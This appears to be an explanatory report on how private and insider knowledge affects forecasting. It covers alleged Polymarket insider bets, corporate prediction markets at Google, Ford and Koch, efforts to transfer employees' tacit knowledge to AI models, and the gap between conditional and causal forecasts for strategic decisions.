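Betting sites often include questions that a few people could answer with near certainty, while tournament organisers leave most of them out. Polymarket's traders, who can stay anonymous, have bet on secret military operations and on search rankings that Google had not yet published. Some of them seem to have known the answers, and their profits are the most direct evidence that private information can improve a forecast.

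### A raid and a confidential tool

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market* that a soldier who had helped plan the raid opened a Polymarket account eight days before it, staked about $33,000 on events such as Maduro losing power by 31 January, and made a profit of about $410,000. ABC57's *Federal prosecutors charge Google engineer for allegedly using insider info* reports that the soldier has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection starts on 7 December, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026).

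If he held the contracts until they paid out, he spent about 7.5 cents for each dollar he received, so other traders must have thought these events unlikely. Such a secret adds less to average accuracy than a profit of twelve times the stake suggests, because if a price of 0.075 is well calibrated, even perfect knowledge improves the expected Brier score by only about 0.07. An airline with flights to Caracas would still have wanted to know about these events in advance.

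In the other criminal case, prosecutors allege that a Google software engineer looked up confidential company data and then risked about $2.75 million on Google-related markets between October and December 2025, making about $1.2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Google told CNN that he had used a tool available to all its employees, ABC57 reports. If so, thousands of people could have looked up facts that no outsider had.

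### Does the secret reach the price?

Outsiders can benefit from what insiders know only if insiders' trades move the price in time. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes a case in which the price barely helped. In the hours before the US and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, six new Polymarket accounts bought contracts on a US strike by that date, some for as little as 10 cents, and made about $1.2 million in total. When one of these accounts first traded, 71 minutes before the news broke, the price implied a probability of only 17%. A language model that copied that price would have forecast 17%, and a longer web search would hardly have helped.

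Prediction markets sometimes do much better than experts. In June 2025, many experts on the Middle East dismissed the prospect of an American strike on Iran, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article cited in Asterisk. Markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and bombers were already on their way. Insiders may have contributed to that price. Sethi reports in *Trading on Violence* that Israel has charged two people with trading on classified information ahead of earlier strikes on Iran. But traders could also have reached 58% by taking President Trump's public statements more seriously than the experts did.

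### Looking for informed trades

Prosecutors can bring a case only if they can find the trader. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says the soldier was easy to trace because he had used a personal email address. Mitts thinks most informed trading is difficult or impossible to detect.

Mitts and his co-author Moran Ofir therefore looked for statistical signs of it in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of an account with a market on five signals:

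- the bet was large compared with other people's bets
- it was large compared with the trader's own usual bets
- it made a profit
- the trader placed it shortly before the event
- the trader bet almost entirely in one direction

Mitts and Ofir scored pairings rather than whole accounts, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about others. Their screen flagged 210,718 pairings, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than they would expect from ordinary trading. They call this a lower bound because they left out positions below $500 and traders who deliberately kept their bets small.

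The win rate is less impressive than it looks. Anyone who buys contracts at 70 cents will win about 70% of the time without special knowledge, so a win rate means little without the prices paid. Profit was also one of the signals used to flag bets, which would raise their win rate even if every win were luck. Mitts and Ofir report that the result was more than 60 standard deviations above chance, but that partly reflects the size of the sample. With 210,718 independent even-money bets, one standard deviation of the win rate is about 0.11 percentage points, so 60 of them come to about 6.5 points.

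The gains were probably very uneven too. They averaged about $680 per pairing, but one account made $553,000 on the Iran strike. Mitts and Ofir accept that they can't prove what any trader knew or see a trader's other positions, which may have lost money.

"Informed" traders include both people who do their own analysis of mostly public data and people who know secrets. In the interview, Mitts counts the county-by-county models that some traders built for the 2024 US presidential election as non-public information, because nobody else had them. But those models presumably relied mostly on polls and past results, which a good forecasting system could also collect. No system could have worked out the date of the raid on Caracas from public data.

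Another study suggests that skilled analysts far outnumber likely insiders. Theis Ingerslev Jensen, Roberto Gómez-Cram and two colleagues found that about 3% of traders (roughly 54,000 accounts) produce Polymarket's accuracy. They tested whether each account's record was better than luck by randomly reversing the direction of its trades and comparing the results. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), they identified 1,950 accounts as candidates for trading on non-public information. Even if all of those belong to the informed 3%, they make up less than 4% of it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the informed traders tend to be the first to react to new information, as one would expect of people who follow the news closely. Undetected insiders could raise the 4%, but there would have to be very many of them to account for most of the market's accuracy.

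### Markets inside companies

Companies have tried to collect their own employees' knowledge with internal prediction markets. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company, which their 2013 draft had identified as Koch Industries, a company that refines oil and makes chemicals, paper and fibres.

Google let all its employees trade in its internal prediction markets, and about 1,500 did between 2005 and 2007. Most of the serious questions were about the company's quarterly goals, such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a product would launch on time. In 2010 Ford invited staff from marketing, engineering and vehicle design to forecast its weekly car sales. Koch picked 58 employees to forecast economic figures, commodity prices and political events, and 57 took part. The rewards were small. Google raffled $10,000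 in prizes each quarter, Ford gave a few $100 gift certificates, and Koch only publicised the names of the best traders.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the market forecasts with those of company experts made at about the same time.

| Company | What employees forecast | Expert forecast used for comparison | Market's reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly sales of six car models | Official company forecast | 26% |
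| Google | Demand for its products | Middle of the ranges an expert drew up for the market | 27% |
| Koch | Economic figures, divided into ranges | Middle of the ranges an expert drew up for the market | 8% |
| Koch | Whether economic figures would pass a threshold | Threshold an expert chose as an even bet | 9% |

Ford's official forecast was the most serious one the markets were compared with, because the company used it to plan production. But Ford had only 78 comparisons, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The gaps at Google and Koch are very unlikely to be luck, though the experts there were only setting up a market and may have put less effort into their forecasts.

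The gains were about three times as large for a company's own sales and users as for economic figures. This fits the idea that employees have useful private information about their own company but not about inflation. Koch's 8–9% gain may show roughly how much pooling many people's judgment helps when they have little private information, and the larger gains at Ford and Google may come from facts that employees knew. The three companies also differed in many other ways, including the number of traders, so this is only suggestive.

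Ford's official forecasters also had information that the traders lacked. In the combination that best fitted actual sales, the market price had a weight of 0.67 and the official forecast 0.38. Ford kept the official forecast from most of the traders, so the price couldn't simply include it.

### Who inside the company knew

Cowgill and Zitzewitz matched employees' bets on Google projects to job records and found that project members and their friends made 10% of the trades. These traders were more optimistic than others and, overall, made neither a clear profit nor a clear loss. Experienced programmers at headquarters who weren't on the project were less optimistic and earned more.

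Traders were most optimistic about deadlines. After allowing for other biases, the two economists estimate that a one-dollar contract on a good project outcome, such as finishing on time, was overpriced by about 24 cents. Team members may have bought these contracts to impress management or because they believed in their own schedules. Optimism across the company also rose by three or four percentage points after a 2% rise in Google's share price and faded within days, which looks more like mood than strategy. The bias largely disappeared by the end of the period, as inexperienced traders learned or left.

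Ford's employees did worst when forecasting other people's tastes. In one set of markets they forecast whether focus groups would like possible new features, such as a vacuum cleaner built into the car. Traders overpriced features that had lukewarm support among employees, and those features seem never to have won enough support from the focus groups. The data cover only 15 days, so traders had little time to learn, but their knowledge of cars may also not have told them what customers want.

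Internal markets can still bring out bad news that managers haven't heard. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) cites a study in which traders in a market at Siemens expected a software project to miss its deadline when the company's planning tools suggested it could be met. At Google, managers failed for six quarters to hire an executive for an important project, as traders had expected. Management changed its plans and made the hire in the following quarter.

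### Why companies close their markets

Few of these markets last, even when they forecast well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects became a well-known failure. The managers may have disliked a public measure of a project's chances before it was finished, or may already have known about the problems and not wanted to discourage staff.

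The law may also keep a company from running prediction markets on the questions where its employees' knowledge is most valuable. If employees' bets reveal that an important project is about to fail, the company may have to tell shareholders or stop its staff from trading its shares. For this reason, Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

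Yagudin and colleagues, who advised the lender Upstart against setting up a prediction market, are much more confident that companies abandon these markets than they are about why. They suspect that the markets take too much time to maintain, and that it is hard to write questions that both interest traders and help managers make decisions. The markets also depend on a few enthusiasts. Google's first one wound down when its founders left, and employees started another in 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. An article in Asterisk by the person who built the second market describes all such institutional trials as small.

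Markets may also be poor at absorbing private information. Yagudin and colleagues cite a review of laboratory experiments in which markets absorbed public information much better than private. This agrees with the Google data, where project members' knowledge didn't lead to profitable trades.

### Managers against outside analysts

Managers don't always forecast their company's profits better than outside analysts do, even though they know far more about the company. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared the two groups' forecasts of annual earnings per share. Analysts were more accurate when a company's profits moved closely with economy-wide factors such as national output or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when profits depended on their own decisions, such as when the company had unusually large inventories, had spare capacity or was making a loss.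 Neither group had an advantage on earnings that moved with the company's industry.

A forecaster with private information can still be less accurate than one without it. Suppose a company's profits are uncertain for two independent reasons: the economy, which contributes 4 units of squared error, and the company's own decisions, which contribute 1. A manager who knows the decisions but nothing special about the economy is left with an error of 4. An analyst who doesn't know the decisions but can remove half the squared error from the economy is left with 2 + 1 = 3, which is better. If the economy instead contributes 1 and the decisions 4, the manager is left with 1 and the analyst with 0.5 + 4 = 4.5.

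The same division appears when the outsider is an AI model. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang (2024) trained an AI analyst on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. It predicted share returns better than most human analysts, especially when there was a lot of relevant public information. Human analysts did better on companies in financial distress and those with many intangible assets, such as brands and unpatented know-how. Combining the human and AI forecasts gave better results and avoided many of the largest errors.

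The human analysts were outsiders too, so their edge probably came from talking to managers and from experience of similar companies. When a company is close to default, its survival can depend on what a few bankers will agree to, which no balance sheet shows. The AI analyst used older machine-learning methods, and a current language model would probably read disclosures and interpret financial distress better. But it still wouldn't know what the bankers are saying unless someone told it.

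Prediction markets can forecast company earnings fairly accurately without inside knowledge. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram reports that the markets called 78% of earnings outcomes correctly one day ahead, compared with 62% for analysts. Large American companies have beaten the analysts' consensus about three times in four in recent years, so a trader who always bet that they would could come close to 78%. Sethi offers better evidence of inside knowledge, pointing to signs of insider trading before earnings announcements at a set of companies that share an auditor, which sees their figures before the public does.

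### Why forecasts of AI progress have been too low

Outsiders have also forecast AI progress badly, though a lack of private information may not be the main reason. In summer 2026, forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving any of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In November, researchers used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

This was one of the yearly underestimates that Alexander describes, though he adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. These misses are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent. If AI improves faster than expected one year, forecasts about mathematics, programming and science will all be too low, so a dozen misses may have a single cause. This explanation works less well for misses in the same direction year after year.

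Some of the error must come from unpublished knowledge inside the laboratories. Laboratories test models before releasing them, so an employee who had watched an unreleased model solve hard problems might have given a probability of 20% or 30% in the summer. Insiders seem to act on what they know about these companies. Mitts and Ofir mention a Polymarket trader who appeared to know in advance about the launch of OpenAI's web browser.

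But missing private information cannot by itself make forecasts too low on average. As in the example of the plant closure, the insider's probabilities average out to the best forecast possible from public data, so when an outsider who reasons well gives events a 5% chance, about 5% of them still happen. If the secrets have usually been good news, she can learn that from the public record and raise all her forecasts. Forecasts that are persistently too low or too high therefore come from using public information badly, unless the record is too short to learn from.

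Private knowledge also explains less of the error in long-range forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave low probabilities to the AI progress that followed, though the experts came closer. AI laboratories had plans in 2022, but nobody had yet built the models that produced those results. The experts seem to have differed from the superforecasters mainly in expecting faster progress from much the same public evidence.

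Outsiders may have relied too much on past frequencies. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Problems in the 26 years since the list appeared, or about 4% a year, which is close to the forecast of 5%. That rate is a sensible starting point if mathematicians keep working as before, but not if AI is improving every few months. Extending a trend is hard too, because the number of Millennium Problems solved by AI stayed at zero until the first solution, even though test scores show that AI is getting better at mathematics.

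The forecasts therefore seem to have been consistently too low more because forecasters used public trends poorly than because they lacked laboratory secrets. Those secrets probably matter most for questions a few months ahead. Researchers could test this by recording forecasts from laboratory staff and outsiders on the same day and comparing them once the results are in. The staff might be too optimistic about their own projects, as Google's were.

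Market prices don't yet give outsiders the information that insiders have. Asterisk found a few dozen prediction markets on AI, with about $25 million in trading. Many of them ask which company will have the top model on a given date, and Kalshi's weekly version uses a ranking based on users' votes. Asterisk doubts that anyone choosing a supplier or writing a regulation could learn much from these markets.

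### What favours insiders

Insiders have the clearest advantage when somebody has already decided or counted the outcome and the public hasn't heard. The soldier allegedly joined the planning for the Caracas raid in early December, less than four weeks before it took place. Google had its confidential data before the public did, and Tesla's staff could count deliveries two days before the company announced them. These advantages are often brief, and they end when the outcome is announced.

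Many of these questions are about timing. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases on prediction markets involved contracts asking whether something would happen by a given date. This may partly reflect how many such contracts the sites offer. But outsiders can often tell that an event is plausible without knowing when it will happen, while the people planning it know the date. The pump maker's question, whether the castings will arrive by 15 March, has the same form.

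Insiders also do better when one organisation controls the outcome. Managers forecast the consequences of their own decisions better than analysts did, but were worse at forecasting the economy. The insiders' advantage also shrinks when the outcome depends on how other people respond. A manager may know that a new car will have a built-in vacuum cleaner and when it goes on sale, but have little more idea than an outsider how many people will want one.

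Insiders can still forecast badly if they have a reason to misjudge or misstate what they know. A Polymarket trader with a secret has money at stake and can trade anonymously, while a project member at Google had only a small chance of a raffle prize, as well as colleagues to support and a manager to please. A company may therefore get a better forecast of whether a project will finish on time from an experienced engineer on a nearby team than from the people doing the work.

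## Can private and tacit knowledge be given to a model?

An experienced programmer at Google or a buyer at a pump maker can improve a forecast only if the forecast reflects what they know. Their employer can try to give that knowledge to a language model through documents, messages and recordings of their work. Alternatively, the employer can ask them for their own probabilities and combine these with the model's.

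### Knowledge that a firm can own

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat local knowledge as an asset, like a piece of equipment, and ask who should own which assets. In their example, a café chain has a headquarters and local managers. Each manager learns what her neighbourhood likes to eat, and the café's ovens are worth nothing without that knowledge. Traditionally, she couldn't hand it over, so the chain could own the ovens but not the knowledge.

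Contracts can't cover every effort a manager might make, so how much she learns depends on what she would keep if she fell out with the chain. Suppose an hour spent learning local tastes adds $60 to revenue, whether she works with the chain or alone. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, she gains $30 from that hour if the chain owns the store and $60 if she does. If she values her effort at $40, she will put in the hour only if she owns the store. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, because it can't use the ovens without her. Local ownership is therefore better in the model, which is consistent with Hayek's view that decisions should be left to the man on the spot.

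Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this case by making local knowledge transferable in three ways. It makes written knowledge easier to use, for example by digitising old operating records. It extracts know-how from traces of skilled work, such as transcripts. It also finds patterns that nobody could have listed, as fraud-detection systems do.

Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the ovens, central ownership is better if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs the model's two cafés together, and α is the share of its value that she could get alone. If α is one half, central ownership is better whenever λ is above 2.5, and it can also be better when λ is smaller.

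Headquarters must also be able to process the information it receives. In a version with 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, central ownership is sure to be better once the multiplier exceeds about 2.4 if headquarters can keep track of only 50 cafés, or about 1.2 if it can keep track of all of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity too, and so to produce larger firms with less local discretion.

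Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies had a central system that used live forecasts of customer traffic to set when staff should mix dough, bake or call in extra help. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest firms' share of US retailing has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

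This evidence is suggestive at best. Concentration has many causes, and most of the rise came before language models. The retail examples also rely on sales data that tills record automatically, which is much easier to transfer than a manager's feel for her customers.

Customer support provides better evidence about tacit knowledge. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollout that gave more than 5,000 support workers an assistant that had learned from successful colleagues' conversations. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most. The successful workers didn't have to explain their methods, because the assistant learned them from the transcripts.

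Recordings can also help forecast events. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) describes 11,627 calls by 79 salespeople at a European telecommunications company. A model could find early signs in the transcripts that a call would fail. The salespeople responded to the same signs, but not strongly enough.

The pump maker's email system records the time of every reply from its foundries, so a model might find the pattern behind the buyer's hunch without her help. But it would have few cases to learn from. If the firm places 200 orders a year with 30 foundries and 10% arrive late, it has 20 late deliveries a year, fewer than one per foundry. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still do better than AI in rare situations and at reading faces and voices, though they expect both advantages to shrink.

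### Knowledge that doesn't exist yet

Two years before their paper, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in a column for Project Syndicate that AI would not make central planning a good idea. One of his reasons concerns political power, and better forecasts wouldn't answer it. He writes that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract grain while millions starved.

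Acemoglu's other reason comes from Hayek, whom he reads as saying that the economy's main problem is adapting to change, so people have to create information as well as use it. An AI trained on existing data can process more of it than any planner could, but Hayek meant knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Acemoglu concludes that even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with such knowledge. He mentions that people call Hayek's critique "computational", the reading Kiesling disputes, but his own argument doesn't depend on computing power.

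When a café manager adds peppermint ice cream to the menu, she finds out whether her customers want it, which no earlier record could have settled. The need for such experiments is a strong objection to a planner who would remove her freedom to try, but a weaker one to a forecaster, who can let her experiment and use the first week's sales. A model connected to the till could have those figures as soon as she does. Until someone runs the experiment, neither she nor the model can have the result.

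Often nobody has written down the information a model would need. This is a more serious difficulty than the one Warren Hatch of Good Judgment described when he told the New York Times that "machines are backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. His claim goes too far, because human forecasters also reason from the past and a model can read a report that someone wrote this morning.

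Moving knowledge into a model may also slow the growth of new knowledge. Cai's *The AI Skill Trap* (2026) presents a theoretical economic model in which workers gain expertise by doing their jobs and AI learns from records of their work. Relying on AI makes workers more productive at first but can slow their learning, which worsens the records AI learns from. Individual workers don't bear the harm they do to the records, so they use AI too much. A buyer who lets a model write all her emails to foundries, for example, might never develop the hunches that would make her worth consulting.

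AI can also add to workers' expertise. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains from AI investment to firm-specific knowledge that workers build up on the job. But it finds these gains in jobs that require AI skills, so the result doesn't rule out a loss of expertise among people who only use the tools.

### Why people keep knowledge to themselves

People may have good reason not to share what they know, even when they could. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 employed Americans. More than 80% said they had knowledge about dealing with clients and managing projects that went beyond their firm's documents and training.

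The three economists model what happens when an employer can train AI on such knowledge. Suppose a buyer adds $100,000 a year to her firm's output and bargains for half of what the firm would lose without her, so it pays her $50,000. If she writes everything down and a model can then produce $60,000 of that output without her, the firm would lose only $40,000 by letting her go, and her pay falls to $20,000. She therefore earns more if she keeps her notes vague. If enough people do this, the firm can end up worse off than it would have been without the AI.

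Cullen and colleagues also tested whether people behave this way. They randomly assigned some participants to watch a video explaining that AI can learn from records of people's work, and the others to watch a similar video without that explanation. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports results from a later version with 971 participants. Of those who saw the explanation, 41% refused a $10 bonus for letting AI train on their past survey answers, compared with 25% of the others. Many of these people earn extra money from surveys, so an AI that answered surveys would compete with them directly. But survey answers are not trade knowledge, and the effect was smaller on a question closer to ordinary jobs. Among people with work information in unofficial messages or AI chat histories, those who had seen the explanation were about 6% less willing to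 share any of it with their employer.

Most of the workers who had seen the explanation wanted the right to sell their own data. In the economists' model, this right removes workers' reason to hide knowledge but can still leave them badly off. If two workers know much the same things, the firm needs data from only one of them, so neither can charge much. Workers can avoid this problem by bargaining as a group, although the model leaves out disagreements within the group.

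People also seem to mind AI reusing their work material more than other professionals reusing it. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals complete simulated tasks, such as negotiating a discount with a customer, and then decide whether others could reuse the material. Those asked about AI agreed less often than those asked about human professionals, and they worried about losing control and being replaced. People who agreed to AI reuse were least willing to share conversations. That could matter for forecasting, because people often mention a problem to a colleague long before they put it in a report.

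An employer might do better by rewarding employees for sharing what they know. Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers*, a trial at a large consulting firm that began in July 2026 and runs until July 2027, lets employees train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of them receive recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities in return.

### Forecasts with and without internal information

The direct way to measure how much internal information affects the accuracy of a model's forecasts is to score its forecasts of the same events with and without that information. Such tests are rare, and the closest ones from 2026 each lack part of the comparison.

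Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, varied the information they gave the model most carefully. Every quarter, Duke University and the Federal Reserve ask chief financial officers to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to guess 3,594 of the unpublished individual answers, using different combinations of information.

| What the model received | Share of the variation in answers that it explained |
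|---|---|
| Profile of the firm | about 10% |
| Web search | about 10% |
| Profile and web search | about 10% |
| The executive's own earlier answers | 31% |
| Earlier answers and profile | 36% |
| All three | 38% |

The private record helped the model about three times as much as all the public information it could find about the firm. Part of this reflects how people use the scale, since an executive who always answers around 70 is easy to predict. But the model also tracked when particular executives became more or less optimistic than usual. In the study, the model predicted opinions, which may be wrong, so the results don't show whether private information improves forecasts of events. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in how much executives expected their firms' revenue to grow, a question closer to a business forecast.

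*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route against real outcomes at the travel company Trip.com. A statistical model made a first forecast, and a language model revised it using the holiday calendar and past sales. Over the nine days of the 2026 Spring Festival holiday, the revision cut the average error from 857 to 102. A second statistical method, which was given the holiday dates, had an error of 507.

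All three methods had the company's sales records, so the gain came from using them better. The language model based its revision mainly on the previous year's festival, and the researchers didn't compare it with a simple rule that copies that pattern. The result also covers only one holiday on one route.

A model given a private fact may not give it enough weight. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) describes an experiment in which two language models forecast company earnings from the same public data and a private estimate, which the researchers changed from unfavourable to favourable. When the public data included the company's past share returns, GPT-6.1 Sol responded less to the change than the other model in 42 of 50 cases. Responding less is sensible if the model had already inferred most of the estimate's content from the public data. It would be a mistake with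 a fact that the public data don't reveal, such as a broken furnace at a supplier.

A model can also collect private information by asking people for it. *Better Together* (2025) studies a hiring process in which an AI system interviewed job applicants for 30 to 40 minutes. The interviews improved predictions most for candidates whose résumés revealed least, such as junior candidates, but only 25% of those invited completed one. Asking also helped in the Dutch fertility contest, where a question about intentions improved predictions most.

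### Leaving the knowledge with the person

Alternatively, people can keep their knowledge to themselves and forecast alongside a model. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 991 people forecast six quantities in November 2023, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea the next month. Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Their errors were 24% smaller than those of a control group, who had a much weaker model that was told not to forecast.

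A third group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Their errors were 28% smaller than the control group's, so the bad advice helped as much as the good. When one unusual question about Bitcoin is excluded, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The bad assistant may have helped because talking a question through is useful even when the suggested number is poor, but the experiment couldn't test this. The experiment also had no group working without AI, and its participants were members of the public who probably had no private information about the six questions.

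Later trials give less reason to expect that adding a person will help. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models, 346 managers and three trained investors to rank 30 technology projects by how much they would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the rankings were made before the results were known. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, and the best person's had 0.45. No combination of people and models beat the best model alone. Everyone had the same information, so the people could contribute only their judgment.

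*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which 77 people forecast live Polymarket questions. Ming later sorted the participants who had a model into three groups by how they had used it.

| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
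| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than people without one and much worse than the models alone. The nine who did well are too few to support firm conclusions, particularly as they worked in teams of three and answered only ten questions each. People who mostly adopted a model's answer scored 0.104, which is odd because the worst of the four models scored 0.071 by itself. The August 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites only one preregistered study and one preliminary pilot on people forecasting with AI.

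Trials in shops and warehouses are closer to a company's own questions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises a large field experiment on retail demand. AI alone did best when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high, while people improved the forecasts when the horizon was long and conditions were stable. Hayek's argument suggests the opposite, because local knowledge should matter most when circumstances change quickly. People may have overreacted to recent events. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an inventory experiment in which people who made the final decision after seeing an automated recommendation did better than the automation alone, but the experiment measured stock decisions, not forecasts.

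None of these experiments deliberately gave people facts that the model lacked, so they provide little evidence about how to combine private knowledge with a model's forecast. When a person and a model know different things, averaging their forecasts can lose information. Suppose 10% of a pump maker's orders arrive late. For one order, the buyer has a hunch and puts the probability of a delay at 0.7, while the model, using news of a port strike, forecasts 0.3. The average is 0.5, which is lower than the buyer's forecast even though the strike makes a delay more likely. If the hunch and the strike are independent evidence, the hunch multiplies the odds of a delay by 21 and the strike multiplies them by about 3.9, giving a combined probability of 0.9. But if her hunch came from hearing about the strike, multiplying by both would count the strike twice, and the forecast should stay near 0.7.

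The firm therefore needs to know roughly what her forecast is based on, even if she can't explain all of it. She should also write down her number before she sees the model's. More than half of Ming's participants who had a model mostly adopted its answer, and a buyer who does that adds nothing to the model's forecast.

### What each route can reach

| Kind of knowledge | Giving it to the model | Asking the person for a forecast |
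|---|---|---|
| Scattered facts, such as a broken furnace | Works if someone records the fact and shares it | Works if the firm asks the right person in time |
| Tacit knowledge, such as a buyer's hunch | Works in part, if the job leaves many records with known outcomes | Works if she has made enough past forecasts to check |
| Knowledge that arises only when someone acts | Works only after the event, once someone records it | Works only after the event, but the person who acted knows first |
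| How a complex system will develop | Helps only where better modelling can extend the forecast | Rarely helps |

Scattered facts are the best candidates for transfer to a model. Most of Hayek's examples, such as an idle machine or surplus stock, would fit in a database that a model can search. The hard part is keeping the database current and giving people a reason to fill it in.

Whether a model can learn tacit knowledge depends on how often the work is repeated. Call centres produce thousands of similar conversations with clear results, so a model can learn from them a skill that Polanyi would have expected to be passed on only through practice. A buyer who deals with a few dozen foundries produces too few cases, so it is easier to ask her for a probability. Giving one also puts her position at less risk than explaining her method would, because the firm still needs her next month. This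 protects her only partly, since Graham and colleagues' results suggest that a model with enough of her past answers could begin to predict the next one.

Neither route works if the person who has the knowledge doesn't want to share it. The foundry's manager knows that the furnace is down, but he doesn't work for the pump maker and may lose the order by admitting it. A contract that charges the foundry less for a late delivery if it gives early warning would give him a reason to speak up, and his warning would improve the forecast whether the buyer or the model received it.

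## How far can strategic decisions rely on AI forecasts?

A late delivery of castings delays a pump maker by a few weeks. A wrong decision about whether to cut the price of its main pump, build a second factory or buy a competitor could do far more harm. These decisions depend on forecasts, which an AI system will produce as readily as it forecasts interest rates. But the tests in which AI systems matched the best human forecasters contained hardly any questions of this kind.

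### How strategic questions differ from tournament questions

The 297 questions that Metaculus scored in its spring tournament all resolved between January and May 2026, and the programs' forecasts did not affect how many cars Tesla delivered. By contrast, the question of whether the pump maker will sell 30% more pumps next year if it cuts its price by 8% is conditional on the firm's own action. If the directors decide against the cut, the question never resolves, and if they go ahead, they will never find out how many pumps they would have sold at the old price.

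Competitors also respond. A rival may match the cut within a week, and its decision may depend on whether it thinks the pump maker is clearing stock or trying to take the rival's customers.

Strategic questions take longer to resolve, and there are fewer of them. A factory may take three years to build and another ten to pay for itself. In the earlier example of two forecasters who differed slightly in skill, it took about 340 outcomes to tell them apart. A firm that made three large decisions a year would need more than a century to collect that many.

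Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' forecasts, says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are thin or conditions are changing fast. It says it has not found language models to be as good as its superforecasters on these questions, though it admits that the sample is small.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens. A causal forecast is the probability of an event if someone makes the other happen. The two differ whenever a third factor tends to cause both events, and decision makers nearly always need the causal forecast.

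In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. It gave 62% if the US passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI models, and 8% if it did not. The model's reasoning was that such a law had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and that if it did pass, some shock had probably forced politicians to act. The same shock would make large damages likely, so a policymaker who compared the two forecasts could wrongly conclude that a pause would make a disaster about eight times more likely.

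Some invented numbers show how misleading the comparison can be. Imagine 10,000 versions of the year, 400 of which contain a shock.

| | Versions with the law | Chance of damage with the law | Versions without the law | Chance of damage without the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 120 | 76% | 280 | 86% |
| No shock | 29 | 4.5% | 9,571 | 5.5% |
| All versions | 149 | 62% | 9,851 | 8% |

Here the law reduces the chance of damage whether or not there is a shock. The conditional forecasts are still 62% with the law and 8% without it, because four in five of the versions with the law also contain a shock. The chance of damage would be 8.7% if none of the 10,000 versions had the law, and 7.4% if the policymaker could impose it in all of them.

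The first two rows suggest a remedy, which Alexander describes after talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. A forecaster can ask about each combination of circumstances separately and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes/no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a circumstance that matters. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no study of how well it works.

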